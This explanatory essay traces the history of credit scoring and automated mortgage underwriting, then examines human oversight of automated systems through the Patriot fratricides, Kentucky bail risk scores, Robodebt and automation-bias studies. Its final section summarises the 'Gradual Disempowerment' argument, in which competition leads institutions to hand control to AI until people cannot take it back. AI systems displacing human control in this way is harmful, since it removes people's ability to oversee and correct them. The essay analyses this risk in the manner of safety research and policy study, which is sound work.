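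Fair Isaac at first built these scorecards separately for each bank. Clients then persuaded it to make generic versions, which ran on the credit bureaus' own computers, and from the late 1980s it sold scores directly. Small lenders with too few past loans for a custom scorecard could buy these scores instead. The scores became known as FICO scores, and the standard version runs from 300 to 850. Under the old system, an applicant rejected by one lender might be accepted by the next, but when lenders use the same score, a mistake in a bureau file can count against that person at all of them.

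### The Equal Credit Opportunity Act

In 1974 the US Congress banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Many lenders had refused to count a wife's earnings in full or had demanded a husband's signature. In 1976 Congress extended the ban to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and receipt of public assistance, and required lenders to tell applicants why they were refused credit.

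Regulation B, the Federal Reserve's regulation under the Act, distinguishes between two kinds of system for evaluating applicants. One is a scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The lender must base such a system on a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, build and test it by accepted statistical methods, and retest it from time to time. The regulation calls any other system judgmental.

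The law lets a qualifying scorecard award points for age, provided that it does not mark down applicants aged 62 or over for their age, but a loan officer using judgement may not treat age in itself as a sign of risk. Lenders may not use sex in either system, even to favour women, who were the better risks in Durand's samples.

### Why lenders gave up their judgement

Historians and sociologists explain the rise of credit scoring in different ways. In *Creditworthy* (2017), the historian Josh Lauer shows scoring emerging after American credit bureaus and stores had collected information on customers for more than a century, and describes a shift from judging character to calculating risk. The sociologist Donncha Marron, in work that Poon summarises, stresses that the state helped by approving statistical methods. Poon gives more weight to Fair Isaac's persistent selling, and argues in Data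 & Society's *What Lenders See* that engineers designed scoring to automate a process, not to understand how individuals behave.

The discrimination law did not start credit scoring, since Fair Isaac installed its first scorecards sixteen years before the law passed. But the law probably helped scoring spread, because a lender accused of bias could point to a tested formula, while one that relied on its officers had to defend each of their decisions. Porter describes a similar pressure, in which distrustful outsiders push officials towards strict rules.

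Saving money was a motive from the beginning. Fair Isaac designed its early scorecards so that some applicants could pass before the lender paid two or three dollars for a credit report. A $32,000 scorecard would pay for itself on that saving alone once the lender had avoided buying roughly 11,000 to 16,000 reports, and a former analyst told Poon that this sometimes happened. Competition mattered more once banks mailed cards nationally, since no bank could interview millions of strangers.

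Scoring also gave head offices more control over their branches. A manager in another city cannot easily tell how well a loan officer judges an applicant's character, but can read a score and count how often the officer overrides it. The hand-over was voluntary for the firm but not for its loan officers, who lost their discretion because their employer decided to remove it.

### Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the mortgage market

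Mortgage lenders adopted scoring decades after card companies did. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large government-backed companies, buy many American mortgages from lenders, so their requirements shape the whole market. *Automated Underwriting* (2003), by Gates, Waldron and Zorn, who all worked for Freddie Mac, reports that during the refinancing boom of 1992–93 lenders ran short of underwriters, the staff who assess applications, and an approved loan took two months on average. Lenders were also suspected of bias. A Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study had found that black and Hispanic applicants were about eight percentage points more likely to be refused a mortgage than white applicants with similar finances.

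In July 1995 Freddie Mac asked lenders to add credit scores to their usual review, as American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring* recounts. Borrowers who scored above 660 needed only a basic review of their credit history, those between 620 and 660 needed a comprehensive one, and those below 620 needed a "particularly detailed" one. Fannie Mae soon adopted the same thresholds. *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009) explains that Fannie Mae had little choice, because lenders had begun sending it loans that Freddie Mac had turned down. Fannie Mae promised not to penalise lenders immediately for ignoring scores, but American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring* judged that lenders had no real alternative.

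Both companies also released programs, Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector and Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, that assess a whole application, including the down payment and the borrower's debts. The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, explained that such programs give a recommendation instead of a number. Loan Prospector rated most loans "accept" or "caution", and never rated a loan "reject". An "accept" was usually final, so in practice the program decided most approvals. A "caution" sent the file to a person, who decided whether to refuse the loan.

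Lenders were slow to sign up. *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reports that a Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 in late 1995, and that several early users doubted they were saving money. In the first half of 1997 the two programs handled less than a quarter of eligible loans. Another refinancing boom followed, and by 2001 they handled just over 60 per cent. In 2023 they assessed around two-thirds of all new American mortgages.

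The programs changed lending standards as well as speed. Manual guidelines normally limited a borrower's debt payments to 36 per cent of income, but a 1996 report found Loan Prospector accepting up to 72 per cent if the application was strong in other ways. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan measured the effect of the new standards by comparing the first lenders to use each program. Both groups had automated, but Desktop Underwriter at first applied Fannie Mae's old manual rules, while Loan Prospector applied new statistical ones. Loan Prospector's users increased lending at high multiples of income by about 17 per cent relative to the other group. Automation itself shortened the time from application to closing by only about two days.

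More credit raised house prices. Where the early Loan Prospector lenders' market share was 4.4 percentage points larger, prices had risen by an extra 1.8 per cent by 1996 and 3.9 per cent by 2000. An earlier study by Christopher Foote, Lara Loewenstein and Paul Willen had found no effect on prices, but it did not compare individual lenders in this way. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan also found that lending and house prices in different counties moved more closely together once lenders there shared a program. Loan officers at different lenders could make different mistakes, but a change to a shared program altered standards simultaneously at every lender that used it.

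### Programs against underwriters

Freddie Mac compared its Loan Prospector program with human underwriters, using nearly 1,000 mortgages that the underwriters had assessed by hand. A large lender had made the loans in 1993 and 1994 under a scheme for lower-income buyers. Susan Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn ran the same files through Loan Prospector and checked which borrowers later fell 90 days behind. The table shows the results for the 1995 version of the program, with the average delinquency rate set at 1.

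| Underwriters | Loan Prospector | Share of loans | Delinquency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 |
| Caution | Accept | 20.8% | 0.21 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 |
| Accept | Caution | 27.5% | 1.75 |

Where the program and the underwriters disagreed, the program was right far more often. Overall, the loans that the underwriters had accepted went bad at 1.03 times the average rate and those they had marked for caution at 0.96 times, so their ratings were no better than chance. The 2000 version of the program accepted 87 per cent of the loans, compared with the underwriters' 52 per cent, and still separated good loans from bad.

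These results favour a product that the researchers' employer was selling, and the sample came from a single scheme. It also included only loans that the lender had made, so the underwriters got no credit for any hopeless applications they had already rejected. Even so, the gap is too wide to dismiss. Gates and Zorn, with Cindy Waldron, later tested successive versions of the program on everyone who had applied through it in 2002. The 1995 version would have accepted about 52 per cent of low- and moderate-income households and the 2002 version 83 per cent. This increase shows wider access, but it doesn't show that the extra loans were safe.

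*The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) uses a car lender's records to measure the financial value of credit scoring. The company sold used cars on credit to people with low incomes, at interest rates near 30 per cent, and fewer than 40 per cent of its loans were repaid in full. Until June 2001, staff at each dealership questioned customers, recorded little of what they learned, and asked everyone for at least $600 down. The company then began scoring applicants. It raised the minimum down payment to as much as $1,500 for the riskiest and let safer customers borrow more for a better car.

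Einav and colleagues compared loans from 2000 with loans from the year after the change. Profit rose by about $1,000 a loan, on an average loan of around $9,000. Among risky customers, the gain came mainly from fewer defaults, because the larger down payment deterred people who were likely to stop paying. Among safer customers, it came from lending more. The comparison has no control group, and the economy weakened between the two periods, but adjusting for local unemployment and house prices hardly changed the result.

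The study is also relevant to head-office control. Dealerships differed widely in profitability before credit scoring was introduced. The 2009 draft found little sign that scoring narrowed the gap, but the published version, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, found that it did. That suggests the formula partly substituted for the skill of the better local managers and helped the weaker dealerships most.

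### Borrowers at 619 and 620

A borrower with a credit score of 619 is almost exactly as risky as one with 620. Yet in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, lenders made many more loans at 620, and those loans defaulted more often. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) examined more than one million home loans from 2001 to 2006, all of them securitised, meaning that a firm had bundled them together and sold investors the right to the payments. Among loans for which borrowers had supplied little proof of income, the paper's main focus, there were more than twice as many just above 620 as just below. Those just above 620 defaulted within two years at a rate 10 to 25 per cent higher than the average of 5 per cent, an increase of roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

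Keys and colleagues reasoned that investors used a score of 620 as a rule of thumb and more readily bought loans to borrowers who scored above it. A lender that expected to sell a loan would lose little if the borrower defaulted, so it had less reason to examine the borrower closely. In their view, the shared score had encouraged lenders to stop gathering the information it left out.

Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, trace the jump to the 1995 letter instead. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae had told lenders to check borrowers with scores below 620 more carefully, and lenders had built that cutoff into their software. Suppose a detailed review costs $200 and catches a quarter of the people who would default, each of whom would cost the lender $20,000. The review pays for itself only if the chance of default is above 4 per cent, since 0.04 × 0.25 × $20,000 = $200. The lender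 therefore reviews a group with a 4.1 per cent risk, which lowers its default rate to about 3.1 per cent, but does not review a group with a 3.9 per cent risk. The group that was safer to begin with then defaults more often, even if the lender keeps every loan.

Bubb and Kaufman's data included loans that lenders kept as well as loans they sold. The number of loans and the default rate both jumped at credit scores of 620 and 660, but the share of loans sold did not. The jumps persisted in 2008 and 2009, after the market for privately securitised mortgages had closed. Keys and colleagues replied that mixing loans bound for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with loans bound for private investors hid the effect. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), Keys, Seru and Vig again found that securitisation affected screening of subprime loans with little documentation. Bubb and Kaufman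 point out that at least 18 per cent of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times, so the two markets were not separate.

Bubb and Kaufman's explanation of the 620 cutoff is better because it accounts for the jumps among loans that lenders did not sell. Securitisation may still have weakened standards in other ways. Both sides agree that lenders examined borrowers below 620 more closely and that this prevented defaults. That is hard to reconcile with the underwriters' poor results in Freddie Mac's test. Perhaps the task was different, since a lender reviewing a doubtful case could ask for more documents or interview the borrower, and so learn something that was not in the file.

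An underwriting program's recommendations also depend on the data people enter. Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006), written as the housing boom was ending, warned that sloppy checks and fraud were making those recommendations worthless.

### Fairness

Scoring removed the loan officer's chance to treat two identical applicants differently, but differences between groups remained because people's credit records reflect their wealth, jobs and past treatment by lenders. In 2007 the Federal Reserve reported to Congress on about 300,000 credit files it had matched with government records of race. On a scale that ranked the whole population from 0 to 100, the average score was about 26 for black people and about 54 for white people.

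The Federal Reserve also found that scores predicted repayment within each group and were not simply a stand-in for race. Black borrowers defaulted somewhat more often than white borrowers with the same score, so by this measure the scores did not understate black borrowers' reliability on average. A lender that used the scores would still refuse a larger share of black applicants than of white applicants. People who judge fairness by equal treatment at the same score and people who judge it by equal approval rates can draw opposite conclusions from these figures.

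An average can also hide errors about individuals. Someone with two accounts and one late payment may get the same score as someone with a long record of trouble. Credit Slips noted in 2006 that mortgage programs ignored rent and utility payments, often the only regular payments that people without loans make. The economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson later found that scores were less accurate for minority and low-income applicants, largely because their files contained less information. They estimated that equally accurate scores would remove about half of the gap in mortgage approvals. Achieving that accuracy would require data that the bureaus do not hold, so a better formula alone would not be enough.

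More powerful statistical models may not help all borrowers equally. Andreas Fuster, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tarun Ramadorai and Ansgar Walther compared machine learning with older methods on American mortgage data. The newer models predicted default better overall, but black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white borrowers to gain from the switch to machine learning.

### Reasons for a refusal

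American applicants have won a right to an explanation, but not a right to have a person reconsider the decision. Regulation B requires a lender to give specific reasons, and telling applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. A lender with a points table can find the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each question with the highest possible. In the example above, an applicant would lose 36 points for having no bank account and 32 for a short time in the job, so the lender would list the bank account first. Machine-learning models have no such table, so lenders must do further calculations to estimate which facts mattered most.

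The European Union went further. Its data protection law, in force since 2018, generally forbids fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. It allows exceptions, for example where the person consents, but the person can then usually ask for human intervention. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, argued that the rule did not apply to it because it only supplied scores and the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice disagreed, ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when accepting or refusing a customer. The court was concerned that otherwise nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

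In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn, in a form an ordinary person could follow, how her data had been used to reach the result. It said that telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but that handing over the algorithm would not. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

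A revised EU directive on consumer credit lets applicants ask for a person to review the assessment and the decision when a lender has used automated processing to judge whether they can repay. National laws were due to apply this from 20 November 2026. The EU's AI Act also classes most AI systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so their makers must test and document them and design them so that a person can overrule them. These duties were to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest, and both the European Parliament and the member states backed a delay.

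### A choice of formulas

American regulators have recently changed which formula mortgage lenders use, without returning the decision to people. In July 2025 the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, announced that lenders could use either the older FICO score or VantageScore 4.0 (Freddie Mac, *VantageScore 4.0 Credit Model Updates*, 2025). The three big credit bureaus own VantageScore. After a limited trial, the agency opened VantageScore 4.0 to all lenders in September 2026 (Once, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*, 2026). That month, 37 per cent of applications to Desktop Underwriter included a VantageScore 4.0 score (Bolivar, *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore*, 2026). The agency aims to make a newer FICO score, FICO 10T, fully available by September 2028 (Once, *FHFA sets target of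 September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*, 2026).

Competition may lower the price of scores, but it gives lenders a new way to influence the result. If a borrower scores 630 on one model and 650 on the other, a lender allowed to choose between them will prefer to submit the 650. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would then receive loans that look safer than they are, much as Fannie Mae did when it lagged behind Freddie Mac in 1995.

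In November 2025, Fannie Mae also dropped its minimum credit score of 620 for loans that go through Desktop Underwriter. It had imposed a firm minimum only after the housing market began to collapse. The program now relies on its own analysis of the whole application, so removing the best-known cut-off in American lending left more of the decision to software.

The federal government has meanwhile withdrawn support for one way of challenging credit scores. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender could break the law by using a neutral rule that disadvantaged a protected group, unless the lender had a sound business reason for the rule and no alternative would have done less harm. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now writes the rules under the 1974 Act, proposed in November 2025 to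 remove the doctrine from those rules, known as Regulation B, and adopted the change in 2026. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, but a refused applicant will find it hard to show intent when the scoring formula never mentions race.

States can still bring cases under their own laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest's model disadvantaged black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate of each applicant's college.

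## What the person left in charge does

A loan officer who doubts a credit score can usually ask the applicant for more documents before deciding. Many people who supervise automatic systems have much less time, and some have almost nothing to check the output against. In Iraq in 2003, American missile crews could stop their air-defence system from firing. Judges in Kentucky could disregard official advice about which defendants to release before trial. In Australia, the government removed a check its staff used to make before claiming money back from people on benefits.

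### Patriot crews in Iraq

Patriot is an American system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist, worked with the system for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built in the 1970s to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower and much busier airspace, where it is easier to mistake one object for another.

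The Army at first told crews not to use Patriot's automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a person to direct each step of the response. After the war, the Army was very pleased with Patriot and began to rely on the automatic mode. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against this but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

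Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery picked it up. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the crew. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes several failures behind this mistake. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were broad enough to include a descending Tornado. The aircraft's identification device, which should have answered a coded signal from the ground, had a fault that the airmen didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted signal. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring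 battery.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They fired, and both airmen died. The crew had followed the rules of engagement and their training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But waiting could have killed the crew if the target had been a real missile.

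Commanders then tried to ensure that somebody took a second look before anything fired, by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby. On 2 April radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The safeguard depended on him knowing that batteries in automatic mode would fire at the track once their launchers were ready, and he either did not know this or did not remember it. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot was killed. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, which Hawley thought unfair.

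The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably stopped every one. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The roughly 60 deployed batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to cause two shootings.

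The Board identified three weaknesses. The identification signals had worked very poorly, as they had in many exercises. Air-defence units shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Crews trained to trust the software were using a largely automatic procedure designed for heavy missile attacks. The Board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

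*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, doubts that better operators would have made much difference, because they would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. It blames the way the Army bought Patriot. Tests had already shown that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody fixed the problem or included it in the training. Hawley also criticises the way the military develops and buys its systems, which he expects to be very hard to change, but he also says the crews' training was too short and relied too much on rote drills. The Tornado case partly supports both criticisms. A crew that had practised with false alarms might have held fire a little longer, but the crew on duty had no good way to tell that this alarm was false.

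After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This gave the Air Force back control, but a ballistic missile can land before permission arrives, so the order largely took Patriot out of the war. The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught operators how to question the computer's classifications. In 2017, however, Hawley reported that training was not much longer, that crews still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

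The general who asked for Hawley's help wanted to know how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and that with a badly trained crew, Patriot becomes "a de facto fully automated system".

### Kentucky's judges and risk scores

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer calls a judge, describes the defendant and the alleged offence, and gets a decision on bail within a few minutes. The judge can require money for release or let the defendant go without it. In 2011 the officer also reported a risk level, based on points for facts such as a pending case or an earlier failure to appear in court. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

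In June 2011 a new state law, passed after a large rise in incarceration, recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge could overrule the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* finds that bail decisions broke from their earlier trend at first after the law. The share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept (2020). The total number of people released rose much less, since many defendants would have paid their bail anyway. Virginia adopted risk scores statewide in 2002, and the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* finds that many judges in both states ignored the recommendations.

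Comparing decisions before and after the 2011 law cannot rule out other causes, because the law also changed other parts of criminal justice. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) therefore uses high-risk defendants as a control group. Judges already knew the risk levels before June 2011, and the law added a recommendation only for low and moderate risk. If decisions changed in low- and moderate-risk cases but not in high-risk cases, the recommendation was probably responsible.

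In about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, the law's recommendation raised releases without money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points. Judges had previously released people this way in 32 per cent of all cases, and the law now recommended it in 90 per cent. By these figures, judges still required money in roughly half of the cases where the law advised against it.

The recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant, yet it affected their decisions. Albright suggests that it did so by protecting them from blame. Suppose money bail keeps half of a group of defendants in jail, and the judge receives 10 units of criticism for each one jailed, an average of 5 per defendant. If the judge releases them all without bail, each has a 10 per cent chance of committing a new crime or missing a court date, for which the judge would receive 60 units of criticism, an average of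 6. The judge therefore demands money. If a recommendation lets the judge share the blame with the legislature, so that the 60 units fall to 40, the average for release drops to 4 and the judge chooses release, even though the defendants are exactly as risky as before.

The same reasoning makes it dangerous to overrule a recommendation to be strict. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed six people. The complaint was partly that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

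Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who handled more cases with Black defendants were less likely to follow it. This gap can arise even if no judge treats the two groups differently. Suppose one judge sees 80 white and 20 Black defendants and releases 60 per cent of each group, while another sees 20 white and 80 Black defendants and releases 40 per cent of each. Together, they release 56 per cent of the white defendants but only 44 per cent of the Black defendants. Albright thinks judges in more racially mixed places may have felt that the recommendation protected them less from political blame, though the results do not prove that motive.

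Kentucky's judges could clearly override the score, but it is less clear that they did so well. According to Stevenson, missed court dates and new crimes before trial rose after the reform, so some of their caution may have been justified. But their return to old habits doesn't show that they could spot the cases in which the score was wrong.

### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every fortnight, and recipients report what they earned in that fortnight, but the tax office holds yearly totals. When the two records disagreed, government staff used to investigate, for example by asking an employer for pay records, before deciding whether someone had been overpaid. They handled about 20,000 cases a year.

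The scheme which Australians came to call Robodebt began as a pilot in 2015 and removed most of this work. By late 2016 a computer was sending about 20,000 letters a week asking people to explain the differences online. If they did not reply, or could not find payslips that might be several years old, the system spread their yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman is out of work for half the year and draws the full benefit. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming.

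| Per fortnight | Out of work (13 fortnights) | In work (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$500 | A$0 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$50 | Not claimed |

The system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$5,850, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings, which people who move on and off benefits seldom have.

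The government was trying to reduce its deficit, and in its 2015 budget it expected the scheme to save well over A$1 billion. Scott Morrison, the minister for social services, had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Much of the saving depended on handling far more cases without paying staff to investigate each one.

Lawyers in Morrison's department had warned in late 2014 that the law did not allow the government to establish debts by averaging, but the proposal that went to cabinet said no new legislation was necessary. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled several times that averaged debts had no legal basis. The government did not risk a public defeat by appealing, and it kept using the method. The next year an outside law firm drafted advice that the practice was unlawful, and officials left the advice as a draft.

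The government ended the scheme only under pressure from a court case. In November 2019 it stopped relying on averaging alone, and days later it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was invalid. It promised refunds in 2020 and agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. The judge who approved the settlement found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

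A Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies. Claimants used evidence from the inquiry to challenge the earlier settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay them another A$475 million.

Robodebt left benefit recipients to correct the computer's errors, but they often no longer had the records. Senior officials could have stopped the scheme at any time. Unlike the Patriot crews, they had years to think and expert advice that the method was wrong. But stopping it would have meant giving up the savings and admitting that earlier debts were unlawful.

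### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the machine did not report it, or to follow the machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor the gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some also had a computer that was supposed to alert them to events. When the computer missed an event, its users noticed it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges.

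Experience makes people less likely to follow a machine's wrong advice, but does not prevent it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were correct 20 per cent of the time and the very experienced ones 46 per cent.

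Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The doctors worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received sound advice throughout and scored about 85 per cent. The other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored about 73 per cent, although the doctors were free to ignore the advice. The sample was small, and written cases leave out the patient, who might have given a doctor reason to doubt the advice.

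Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2025) studied how time pressure affected 28 pathology specialists estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved their estimates overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the specialists rely more heavily on the wrong advice when it happened.

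Kentucky's judges show that people do not always defer to machines. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found in experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to accept advice, especially from a source that is usually right.

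### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many governments respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's errors, which the evidence mostly contradicts. He also argued that the policies reassure the public, which lets agencies adopt flawed systems that people might otherwise reject. When something goes wrong, the agency or the software company can blame the person who was supposed to be watching. Similarly, the Army board wanted to reprimand the Patriot officer, although the faults in the system were years old.

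Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to show that an algorithm was suitable for the decision at all, and produce evidence that its proposed oversight worked. The agency could go ahead only after the public had a chance to review the plan.

The people left in charge do sometimes catch the errors. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which to investigate. The staff use a risk score, but a software fault had made the system miscalculate some of the scores. They were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override some scores. Robodebt also suggests that human checks can catch errors, since an ordinary look at someone's payslips would have exposed many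 of the false debts.

This evidence does not justify a rule that merely requires a person to be present. But Green does not propose removing people, and he wants agencies to produce evidence like the Allegheny study. His argument is weakest where an agency already uses an algorithm and cannot quickly replace it, because even imperfect oversight may then prevent some harm.

### What makes an override real

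A person needs enough time to check a second source as well as press a button. The Patriot crew's minute might have been enough if they had had a direct line to someone who knew where the Tornado was. A pause alone does little, as the standby order showed. Similarly, a stock-market circuit breaker helps only if traders use the halt to reconsider.

The second source must also be unaffected by the machine's error. A supervisor who sees only the machine's conclusion can only agree with it or guess whether it is wrong. Allegheny's staff had heard the caller and could read the family's records. Petrov could ask whether ground radar had seen the missiles that his satellite system reported.

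Training has to include cases where the machine is wrong. The Patriot crews of 2003 had practised recognising threats but not false alarms, so they had not learned when to hesitate. A later Navy investigation found that rushed training and failed equipment had contributed when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024, according to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025).

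Protection from blame is the hardest condition to meet, because it can discourage people from overriding the machine. If they are protected only when they follow it, most will follow it. They need to know that a reasonable override will not end their career, even if it turns out badly. Someone must also be able to stop the whole system without suffering for it, a condition that was missing among Robodebt's leaders.

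An organisation can test whether its override works by planting errors and counting how many its staff catch. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real luggage. The planted images also keep screeners in practice, which is a partial answer to the general's question about boredom. A missile crew could run such a test only in a simulator, but a court or a benefits office could mix invented files in with its real cases, as long as someone removed them before they affected anyone.

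## What the cases say about handing decisions to AI

An organisation that plants errors to test its staff still wants people to catch the machine's mistakes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that organisations may stop wanting this. They describe a future in which no AI system has to rebel or deceive anyone, but competition leads companies and governments to gradually replace people with AI until people have too little influence to reverse the process.

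### The gradual disempowerment argument

Institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a more important reason is that institutions need people to function. A government that orders troops to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will obey. Companies need workers, and because workers spend their wages, companies make what workers want. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent.

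Oil-funded states are the closest existing example of governments that depend less on their people. They need little tax from their citizens, so their citizens have less influence over them. If AI did most of the work and taxes on its profits supplied most government revenue, other governments could also come to depend less on their people.

The argument rests on five premises:

1. Institutions serve people largely because they depend on them.
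2. AI will be able to replace people in nearly all of this work.
3. Competition punishes those who keep people in place.
4. When one institution stops serving people, the others tend to follow instead of correcting it.
5. By the time people want control back, they will have lost the means to take it.

The fourth premise is the least obvious. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone with taxes on AI companies. This solves the problem of income but weakens people's political position, because they now depend on the state for their living and the state no longer depends on them for revenue.

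The historical cases bear most directly on competition and on taking control back, though they provide no evidence about what AI will be able to do. The evidence on those two topics is mixed. Futures trading fits the argument well. LIFFE lost most of its Bund business to an electronic rival within a year, and no large exchange has returned to pit trading. Fannie Mae adopted credit scores partly because Freddie Mac already had.

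Nuclear-armed states also compete with no authority above them, yet they have generally left the decision to launch with people. The reason may be that a mistake would do far more damage. A trading firm that removes human approval gains speed on every trade and usually loses little when one goes wrong, while a state that removed its leader from the launch decision would save a few minutes and risk destroying itself. If this explanation is right, competition removes people fastest where mistakes do little harm or where someone else suffers the harm.

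Automated exchanges also remained under outside control. After the crash of 1987 and the flash crash of 2010, regulators and exchanges applied circuit breakers and price bands across the American stock market, so no exchange had to adopt them alone and lose business. These rules changed what the machines could do, though they did not bring back the floor traders. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such rules could help but expect them to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more profit it costs them. They also think the limits would need international agreement.

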